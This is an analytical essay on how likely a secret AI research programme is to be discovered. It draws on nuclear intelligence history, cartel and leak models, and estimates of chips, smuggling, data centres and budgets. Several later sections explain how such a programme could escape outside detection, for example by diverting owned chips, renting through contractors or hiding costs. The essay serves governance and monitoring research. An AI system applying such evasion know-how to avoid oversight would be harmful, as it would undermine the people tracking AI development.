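Bollfrass found that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, which suggests that the famous failures make agencies look less reliable than they are. But when agencies have been wrong since the 1960s, they have underestimated a programme ten times as often as they have overestimated it. Many of the estimates also concerned countries already under suspicion, so we can't infer from the accuracy rate how often an agency would notice a programme it had no reason to look for.

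The most common gaps in intelligence agencies' knowledge were a programme's purpose and progress. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* examines several programmes where American officials knew that a state wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not what it intended to do with them or how well its research was going. American officials first learned of India's May 1998 nuclear test from CNN.

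Governments usually knew more than the public and sometimes kept it to themselves for years, so their silence is poor evidence that they have found nothing. Britain and the United States knew about Biopreparat for more than two years before Russia admitted the military's role at Sverdlovsk. Israel and the United States held back what they knew about Syria's reactor for months after Israel bombed it. News of Dimona reached the papers quickly, but partly because the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission leaked it.

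### Is AI research like a uranium plant or a mathematical idea?

AI research physically resembles some nuclear plants much more than others. The National Academies estimate that a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and that infrared satellites would detect it. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for ten bombs needs only about 300 kilowatts and 10,000 square metres, like many large commercial buildings. The frontier training run in Parshall's calculation uses 32 megawatts, which is an eighth of the reactor's heat but more than 100 times the centrifuge plant's power. An experiment on eight chips would use only around 13 kilowatts.

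An analyst can also learn less from a data centre's heat than from a reactor's, because large data centres are common and large reactors are rare. The closest historical parallel may therefore be Soviet activity inside buildings that the Americans had already found.

Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that produced material for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tried hard to hide these sites. It built its first plutonium complex beside a lake, partly to avoid needing cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed the site. American analysts could estimate how much power the enrichment plants used from satellite images and studies of the electricity grid. They did not know how much enriched uranium the plants produced, because they could not tell how efficiently the plants used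 that power.

They also missed a change of technology. The Soviet Union was replacing gaseous diffusion, its old enrichment method, with centrifuges, which need far less electricity. It opened a pilot plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964. In an estimate from that year, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the old plants were so large. An Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project had even patented the design in the West after going home. Soviet officials decided not to protest, since a complaint would have shown that they cared about centrifuges. According to their chief designer, the industrial use of centrifuges stayed secret for more than 30 years.

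A better training algorithm would let a data centre produce more with the same electricity, as centrifuges did for those plants. Outsiders might know the building, its owner and its electricity use and still badly underestimate what it was producing.

GCHQ's experience suggests that an idea is easiest to hide when nobody uses it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance, because armies could already distribute keys through their chain of command. Campbell adds that Williamson came to doubt the whole theory and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, but could not seek it outside the agency. So GCHQ built little on its discovery and left little for anyone to notice. A programme for recursive self-improvement would need chips because it would have to use its ideas.

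A secret idea may also stop giving its owner an advantage long before it becomes public. Researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method about three and a half years after he wrote it down, though the public did not learn of his work for another twenty years. Far more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, so somebody else might find a useful training method sooner. But a programme that used its lead to make further discoveries might stay ahead even after outsiders found its original idea.

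In one respect, AI is easier to steal than uranium or bombs. Soviet spies could bring home drawings, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and produce the plutonium. A spy with unrestricted access to a model's weights could copy the finished product, as AI Frontiers points out, and the spy's government could run it on its own chips. A rival might therefore learn very early exactly how far a secret programme had got, and say nothing for fear of alerting its owners to the leak.

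## Can a discovery rate be calculated from past cases?

Anyone can calculate a yearly rate of discovery from past cases, but the result will probably be too high because the known cases are only the secret programmes that somebody found. Including undiscovered programmes would lower the rate.

### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model gives a secret programme the same chance of discovery every year, whatever its age. If that chance is *h*, the chance of staying hidden for *t* years is

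(1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With *h* at 15%, 85% of programmes are still hidden after one year, 72% after two and 44% after five.

An estimate of *h* is the number of discoveries divided by the total number of years that the programmes spent hidden. If ten programmes came to light after eight years on average, there were 10 discoveries in 80 years of secrecy, or 12.5% a year. If five more programmes are still hidden after twenty years, they add 100 years of secrecy and no discoveries, so the true rate is 10 in 180, or 5.6%. The chance that a programme stays hidden for five years then rises from 51% to 75%.

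Medical researchers deal with a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can correct for it because they know how many of these patients there are. Someone studying secret programmes doesn't know how many, if any, remain undiscovered.

Applying the same calculation to the eight programmes, from the Manhattan Project to GCHQ's cryptography, gives a discovery rate of 9% a year, because they stayed hidden from the public for a total of about 89 years. That total treats Israel's secret as its reactor and Iran's as the plant at Natanz. Counting Israel's weapons and Iran's centrifuge research instead raises the total to about 130 years and lowers the rate by about a third, to 6%, before any allowance for missing programmes.

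### What economists learned from cartels

Economists face this problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) discusses earlier estimates based on how long convicted cartels had lasted. One estimate, from 184 American convictions between 1961 and 1988, was 13% to 17% a year. Another, from 86 European convictions, was about 13%. Many economists treated these figures as a cartel's yearly chance of getting caught.

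The figures measure how quickly cartels end, and discovery is only one way to end. If the authorities caught 5% of active cartels each year and another 10% fell apart unnoticed, cartels would disappear at 15% a year and last a little under seven years on average. The ones caught would last just as long on average, because the authorities would be sampling from the same shrinking population. A researcher who looked only at convictions would miss two-thirds of the cartels and calculate a rate of 15%, three times the real annual chance of getting caught.

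So even if the discovered cartels are typical in how long they lasted, we can't infer from them how many others escaped discovery. As Harrington and Wei point out, the same data are compatible with almost every cartel escaping or almost none. At best, the estimated rate is an upper limit on the chance of discovery. Secret research programmes can also end quietly. A government may cut the funding, or a company may announce the results as an ordinary product and never mention how long it had them.

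Real cartels also differ from one another. If some are easier to catch, they will be overrepresented among discovered cartels, which will then have lasted for less time than cartels in general. If some are more likely to collapse, they tend to vanish before anyone finds them, so discovered cartels will have lasted longer than cartels in general. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the average lifetime of discovered cartels differed from that of all cartels by less than 20%, though the gap could reach about 34%. The average lifetime of discovered cartels is therefore a decent guide to how long cartels last, but a poor guide to how often the authorities find them.

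Differences between programmes also make the constant-rate model overstate the chance of finding programmes that have long been hidden. Suppose half of all programmes are careless, with a 30% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 2% chance. A constant rate equal to the average, 16%, would leave 42% of programmes hidden after five years. With the two separate rates, 54% would still be hidden, and about five in six of those would be careful. The longer a programme has stayed hidden, the more likely it is to be careful.

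### What nuclear records can supply

Secret nuclear weapons programmes are better documented than any other kind of secret programme. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) lists 253 plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium that were built between 1939 and 2012. It gives the dates of their construction and operation, and marks those that a government may have built in secret. The documentation for one version, *nl_1.2_df*, describes the list as covering "all known" plants of these kinds.

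The main problem is that the dataset includes only known plants, so its count of secretly built plants is a minimum. The published description also mentions no date of discovery, which a researcher would have to add from each plant's history before calculating a rate. One weapons programme can build several plants, so the 253 plants provide far fewer than 253 independent tests of secrecy. The dataset would still be a good starting point for studying how long secret plants stayed hidden from those who eventually found them.

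Another approach is to ask how often intelligence agencies were right. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American assessments of 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb between the 1940s and the 1990s, including wartime Germany and Iraq. The United States overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, according to Koch's 2010 magazine article about the research, *Weapons grade*. Montgomery blamed policy for many of the errors, because assessments of a country tended to become more alarming as relations with it got worse. He and Adam Mount wrote up the research as *Misestimation*, which the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* lists as due for publication in 2014. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called the American record uneven, with both overestimates and underestimates.

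In Alex Bollfrass's count for Good Authority, by contrast, underestimates far outnumbered overestimates. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. The results probably differ partly because Montgomery counted countries, while Bollfrass counted individual assessments. A single country can be the subject of dozens of accurate assessments and one famous mistake.

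Scoring the assessments also takes judgement. A British report in 1969 predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but not very useful. Scores can also change when new evidence appears. Speaking in the summer of 2010, Montgomery regarded the American claim that North Korea was enriching uranium as dubious. That November, North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

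Neither body of work gives a discovery rate, because both start with countries that somebody already suspected. The studies are more useful for estimating false alarms. If nine of Montgomery's 16 cases really were overestimates, experts with secret sources can easily believe a programme is further along than it is.

The record of arms-control inspections looks almost perfect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the systems that check compliance with three kinds of nuclear treaty: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, and the older inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. But in all of those cases, either other people exposed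 the weapons programme or the government abandoned it before the government had a bomb.

The strongest systems have no known failures, but this is weak evidence because each had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches only half of all cheats would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Any cheat that it missed, and that nobody has exposed since, would count as compliance. These systems also had inspectors, declared sites and treaties, none of which AI research has at present. The older inspections that missed undeclared sites are therefore a closer comparison, though even they would overstate the chance of discovering a secret AI programme.

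### A formula for leaks

These records are all counts of programmes or assessments. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, instead counted the people who would have to keep each secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by calculating how long that many people could keep quiet.

Let *p* be the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If there are *N* insiders, the chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance that somebody does is

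*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*tφ*</sup>

where *e* is the constant 2.718.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. In the third, the FBI kept using unsound forensic methods despite hundreds of complaint letters from one of its scientists. Grimes assumed each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to *p*.

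The table gives his inputs and estimates. The last two columns show what his formula gives for a programme with 1,000 insiders and for one with 129,000, about the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | *p*, per million people per year | Exposed within two years, 1,000 insiders | Exposed within two years, 129,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
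| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.8% | 56% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.8% | 57% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 35% | 86% |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to give the conspirators every advantage. At that rate, a programme as large as the Manhattan Project would be roughly 70 times as likely to be exposed within two years as one with 1,000 insiders. He calculated that about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. The model is therefore strong evidence against a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants, but very weak evidence against a secret AI laboratory with a few hundred.

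The formula underestimates the chance of exposure when there are many insiders. It treats *φ*, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this caps the chance of exposure within two years at 86%, however many insiders there are. If each of 129,000 people independently had a four-in-a-million chance of leaking each year, the two-year figure would be about 65%, not the 56% the formula gives. For 1,000 people the difference is negligible. Grimes also made a calculus error that affected cases where the number of insiders changes over time. He fixed it in *Correction* (2016), and the results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

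### Objections to the leak model

The most important criticism is that Grimes calibrated his model only on secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that three exposed cases can't show how long secrets usually last, because nobody knows how many secrets have never come to light. Suppose for every programme like PRISM that leaked, 99 of the same size stayed secret for just as long. The real leak rate would then be about a hundred times lower than Grimes's estimate.

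Grimes acknowledged that this could make his estimate too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the number who knew about it could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the leak rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure, and a programme with 1,000 insiders would have a 49% chance of exposure within two years instead of 0.8%.

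So one error makes the rate too high and the other makes it too low, and nobody knows which is larger. Because of the headcount problem, a rate calculated from an agency's whole staff applies only to other whole staffs. Multiplying it by the few hundred people at an AI company who understand a secret project would be a mistake, because the rate is based on a headcount made up mostly of people who know nothing about the secret.

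Hagen also objects that a leak often isn't enough. Three insiders had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance with little effect before Snowden did so with documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972, even though researchers had been publishing its results in medical journals all along. The Manhattan Project also leaked badly, but to Moscow rather than to the public. An AI researcher who claimed that machines were secretly running a company's research would face the same difficulty, because outsiders have heard many exaggerated claims about AI and would want to see internal records.

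Secrets also do not all leak at the same rate. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is that a secret is more likely to come out if an insider has little to lose and much to gain by talking. An intelligence officer who talks may go to prison. An AI company employee who talks might lose shares worth millions, but might also believe that the public is in danger. The employee could also take a job with a rival and say nothing in public. These differences could easily matter more than the number of insiders.

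### Choosing a reference class

Turning any of this into a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that a secret AI programme is supposed to resemble. The table shows how much the rate depends on this choice. None of the figures corrects for undiscovered programmes.

| Source of the rate | Discovered per year | Still hidden after two years | Still hidden after five years |
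|---|---|---|---|
| Eight historical programmes | 9% | 83% | 62% |
| The same eight, counting Israel's weapons and Iran's research | 6% | 88% | 73% |
| Convicted American cartels | 15% | 72% | 44% |
| Grimes's model, 1,000 insiders, PRISM leak rate | 0.4% | 99% | 98% |
| Grimes's model, 1,000 insiders, FBI leak rate | 20% | 65% | 34% |

A good reference class should match the programme in the factors that lead to discovery: how many people understand the secret, how large the buildings are, who is looking for the programme and what insiders gain by talking. Subject matter is less important. A centrifuge plant and a data centre involve very different science, but either can look like an ordinary industrial building from outside.

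Secret weapons programmes are the natural comparison for a state programme, because they had government money and security clearances, and foreign spies tried to find them. For a company, cartels are a closer comparison in some ways, because they involve private firms and a few people with a financial reason to keep quiet. But cartels are illegal, customers have reason to complain about them, and many governments offer leniency to the first member that confesses. A company that secretly automates its research may be breaking no law, in which case nobody inside has a penalty to escape by confessing. This is a reason to expect fewer discoveries than among cartels, although journalists' interest in the leading AI companies is a reason to expect more.

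There is hardly any suitable class of past cases for an unknown group. The closest match for a few researchers with a clever idea may be GCHQ's cryptographers, who kept their secret for almost 28 years. One discovery in 28 years is a rate of 3.6% a year, but a single undiscovered secret of the same length would halve it. A class this narrow has too few cases to give a stable rate, and broadening it would add cases that may have nothing to do with the question.

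A discovery rate also depends on the period it covers. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that detection has improved in sudden steps, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to much stronger inspection powers, and the exposure of a Pakistani-run smuggling network led investigators to combine trade and shipping data. A rate averaged over the years before and after such a step is accurate for neither period. Detection of hidden AI projects may not have had such a step yet, as no government has announced a search for them. The rate also depends on who is looking. Bollfrass found that continental European agencies got half of their nuclear assessments wrong, a much worse record than that of the American and British agencies.

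A rate of between 5% and 15% a year seems defensible for public discovery of a large state programme. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because counting undiscovered programmes could only lower the rate. The rate could be much lower for a small programme, or for one inside a company that already has the chips and staff. The evidence doesn't justify a more precise estimate.

### A secret only a few years old

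Whatever the discovery rate, finding a secret programme takes time, and any serious attempt at recursive self-improvement is probably new. AI systems became useful for doing research only recently, and OpenAI did not announce its automated research intern until September 2026. A hidden programme that depends on comparable systems is unlikely to be more than two or three years old, unless its owners were far ahead of everyone else.

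At a discovery rate of 5% to 15% a year, 61% to 90% of such programmes would still be hidden after two or three years. None of the eight historical programmes became public in much less than two years. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, reaches a similar conclusion about conspiracy theories in general. The argument that somebody would have talked by now is weak against new secrets, because insiders may be slow to talk and investigations take time. It is also weak against small groups that never need to recruit more people. Only a calculation like Grimes's can be evidence that a new secret doesn't exist, and only if the secret would involve a great many people.

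The constant-rate model probably overstates the chance of discovery in those first years. A new programme has few staff and, like Iran's early centrifuge research, may have no large building of its own. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year for the first three years and rises only when the programme expands, 86% of programmes would still be hidden after three years. At a constant 15% a year, only 61% would be.

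Waiting for a few secret AI programmes to be discovered wouldn't quickly solve the problem either. If the first ones began three years ago, every one found so far must have stayed hidden for three years or less. Dividing the number of discoveries by the total years those discovered programmes stayed secret would then give a rate of at least 33% a year, even if nine out of ten programmes were still hidden.

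## What can spending, chips and electricity reveal?

Most of the secret programmes in the historical record came to light through insiders or spies. An analyst without such a source could add up all the chips, electricity or money going into AI, subtract what known projects use, and treat the remainder as a possible hidden project. This works only if the errors in the totals are smaller than the hidden project, and in AI they are usually larger, often by several times.

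### When the error is larger than the project

The world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that figure is right to within 10%, the true total could be 22 million, and an analyst who had accounted for the use of 20 million could still have missed 2 million. That is four times what the hidden Chinese project has in the *AI 2040* scenario, and probably more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

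The known uses have errors too, and subtraction combines them with the errors in the total. Say the analyst can account for 18 million of the 20 million, again to within 10%. The total is then uncertain by 2 million and the uses by 1.8 million. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the remainder is

√(2² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.7 million

The remainder is therefore 2 million plus or minus 2.7 million, so it could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5 million. To notice a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the analyst would have to know both figures to better than 2%.

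Nobody outside the chip companies comes close to that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on the companies' revenues and estimated prices, and most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. A rare chance to check its figures came in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million chips of its newest generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI had calculated 2.54 million, about 15% too few. The 460,000 chips it missed have the computing power of more than a million H100s, although it had also overcounted the previous generation by about 300,000 chips. The errors probably have ordinary causes, such as slightly wrong prices.

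Another gap arises because chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to use, and the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, about 7% of all the computing power ever sold would have been delivered in the latest month. With a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a one-month delay would leave roughly 1.5 million delivered but not yet in use.

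How the chips are used is even harder to estimate than their total number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers that total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between research, cloud customers and its own products.

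That leaves about 14 million outside the five developers, nearly all probably in ordinary use. Large technology companies rent some chips to customers and use others to choose advertisements and recommend videos. According to Epoch AI, smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that train their own models hold many of the rest. Sovereign AI projects, which governments outside the United States support, accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of these projects, despite the name.

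### Smuggled chips in China

Smuggled chips are the best-documented large stock of chips whose owners are mostly unknown. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, using two methods that should give roughly the same answer.

The first method starts with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The detection rate was largely a guess, with a median of about 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, informed partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, the same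 cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%. The method's median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts with the number of sellers in China, which reporters had put at 70 to 100 in 2024. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each one's annual sales, typically about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid middlemen. The median was about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combined median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

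Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and one of them is inferred from a gap between imports and inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are more than a third of the reported imports, too many for miscounting to explain. The gap was detectable because both figures covered the same company, but it didn't show where the chips had gone. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none had reached China.

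The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published an earlier estimate. Its June 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median for the same year was 169,000. The estimates differ more in computing power, because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch converted the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents and its own to 159,000.

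This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch took much of its second method from CNAS. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also builds on the CNAS figure, and gives a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion. The 72,000 added because of this one case is more than the entire computing stock of many AI companies.

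Epoch's interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so a hidden project could fit within it. Smuggled chips would also suit a secret programme, because manufacturers have no record of the final buyer. But chips spread across a country are very different from a cluster in one place. Many of the known orders were for a few hundred chips, and one of the largest, worth $120 million, was for an electrical appliance maker.

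Ordinary demand can also explain chip smuggling. American chips are better than most Chinese ones, and Chinese companies want them for the same reasons as everyone else. Of 22 notable AI models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise them online. Smugglers mostly hide the part of the trade that breaks American law. We would expect about as much smuggling whether or not the Chinese government had a secret project, so the existence of smuggling has a likelihood ratio very close to 1.

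### China's "dark" computing power

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public listings suggested. The story also ran in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). It compared an official total of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

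Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that a vice-minister announced the official figure at a press conference on 21 April. Three months earlier, the same ministry had announced 1,590 exaflops for 2025, according to China Daily (2026). The government is not hiding the total, since it announces it publicly.

The gap comes mostly from comparing different measures. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. AI can use shorter, less precise numbers, which chips handle much faster. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) notes that an earlier official total, 788 exaflops in June 2025, was in 16-bit format. Even according to the newspaper story, the two measures are not directly comparable, and 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 by the stricter 64-bit standard. That alone reduces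 the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 750.

The TOP500 also leaves out most AI data centres, since it ranks individual machines whose owners choose to submit them. The same comparison would make the United States look just as suspicious. Tao cites an Epoch estimate that the country has about 70% of the world's AI computing power. That would be 14 million H100-equivalents, or around 14,000 exaflops in 16-bit format, which is more than 3,000 times the combined capacity of the three largest American machines on the list. Few people would infer a secret American programme from this gap, because Microsoft's and Google's data centres are well known.

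A better test compares the official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops with an independent count of chips. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the official total equals about 1.9 million H100s, assuming the ministry still uses the 16-bit format. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China: about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The match is partly luck, because the smuggling figure is so uncertain, but there is no sign of the dark pool when both totals are in the same units.

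The TOP500 had been missing a large machine. In June 2026 LineShine, a previously unlisted system in Shenzhen, entered in first place with 2.2 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is about seven times the combined total for China implied by the April story. One of the ranking's founders had explained in 2023 that China stopped submitting its most advanced machines because of political tensions and export controls.

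LineShine shows that a state can build the world's fastest listed supercomputer before outsiders can rank it. But it has no specialised AI chips, and it came fourth in a test that uses less precise numbers. Experts cited by Tech Wire Asia (2026) said its ranking did not make it the fastest system for AI. The list had therefore missed a real system, but one that had little to do with AI. The newspaper's ratio pointed to an enormous AI stock that the official statistics already included.

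### Tracking data centres by satellite and permit

Counting buildings avoids some of the problems with counting sales. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, local news and satellite images. Its researchers distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then search local permit records, such as air-quality permits, which often list the number of diesel generators and the power of each.

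Researchers can estimate a site's electricity use from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated that the towers could remove 210 megawatts of heat, almost exactly what a permit stated. But for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

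By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. According to Epoch, the 13 sites it listed in November 2025 held about 15%. The share tripled as Epoch added sites, which suggests that much of the remaining 54% is untracked only because nobody has catalogued it yet. Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. Data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, and some of Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

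A site's electricity use alone doesn't show how much computing it can do, because some chips do more with each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt. With chips as efficient as those in Abilene, the Chinese site could do as much computing as about 210,000 H100s, and its cooling equipment could look the same from above.

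Outsiders also can't tell from a building whose work is running inside. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and the public details of the contracts often don't show how much of each site each company has. A government could rent part of a site through a contractor, or a company could move some of its chips from answering customers' questions to running research agents. Neither would require new construction or a permit. The largest site that Epoch tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a third of it could hold the whole hidden project from *AI 2040*.

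National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a secret project. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, a project with 500,000 would use about 5.7 terawatt-hours a year. Global Neighbours reports that computing in China used 196 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the project would account for about 3% of the total. But Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of estimates for Chinese data centres' electricity use that year, from around 100 to 200 terawatt-hours, a gap about 17 times the project's annual use.

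### Too much computing for the public services?

Another approach is to estimate how much computing a country or company needs for the services that people can see. If it has far more, the excess might be going to something secret. Nick Corvino tried to estimate this need for China in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article to ChinaTalk's chip count of the same title.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve customers are idle part of the time, so he assumed they were 55% busy and estimated that China would need about 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brought his minimum to around 558,000.

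ChinaTalk had counted 2.8 million chips, including about a million that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Corvino explained this apparently enormous surplus by saying that only about 20% of a country's chips are in use at a given moment, because many are in transit, being installed, waiting for the next training run or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% also gives 2.8 million, and the two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand.

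The agreement is less impressive because the 20% is an assumption rather than a measurement. Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100-equivalents. Near the middle of that range, changing the assumption by one percentage point changes the total by about 140,000. An analyst who started from a surplus of 2 million could explain all of it as idle chips or claim that much of it was in secret use, and this method couldn't show which explanation was right.

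Part of the demand estimate is also guesswork. Corvino allowed 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, industrial systems and uses related to the military, the category that would include a secret programme. He had less confidence in this figure than in any other, and noted that military AI leaves almost no public trace.

The method fails for a different reason at a leading AI company, where outsiders already expect to find far more chips than the products need. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. With a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, the research half would be about 870,000. A secret effort to automate research could use many of these research chips without creating a surplus, because the company already reports the work as research.

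The calculation could be more useful for a group with no acknowledged research. If a little-known firm had 100,000 H100-equivalents, no cloud customers and a product that needed only 5,000, it would be hard to explain the other 95,000 as idle capacity. But outsiders would struggle to learn that the firm owned the chips and had no cloud customers, because private companies rarely publish either fact.

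### Classified budgets and company accounts

Money is the most general input, and governments publish some totals even for secret work. In the United States, the director of national intelligence discloses a single total for the national intelligence budget each year, which was $65.7 billion in the 2022 financial year and $71.7 billion in 2023. The government doesn't publish how much each agency gets or what the money buys. The public saw a detailed breakdown in 2013 only because Edward Snowden leaked one.

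A published budget can rule out a programme that would cost more than the total. The national superintelligence project that Harris and Harris described would cost more than $300 billion a year, over four times the entire 2023 intelligence budget, so that budget could not be paying for it. This does not rule out other sources of money. The Pentagon has classified programmes of its own, and a government that worked through a private company could let investors pay for most of the hardware.

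Smaller programmes would fit easily within the budget. In Epoch's cost model, a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including the chips. With modern American chips, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $16 billion. Spread over four years, that is $4 billion a year, less than the budget's growth between 2022 and 2023. An analyst who noticed the growth could not tell whether it had paid for AI, satellites, salaries or inflation. A project a tenth as large would be too small to notice in the total.

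The same project would be more expensive for a state that had to use its own chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and at the same cost per unit of computing power, 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $40 billion. But China doesn't publish an intelligence budget, and its official defence budget is a single large figure with little detail. It could also spread the cost across provinces, state banks and companies, many of which already finance ordinary data centres.

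Company accounts are more detailed than classified budgets but, as Epoch AI points out, the largest technology companies don't separate AI from the rest of the capital spending they report each quarter. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025, so a $16 billion project would have been about 15% of the total, and investors would have seen only more infrastructure spending. A company that diverted chips it already owned would not have to report any additional spending.

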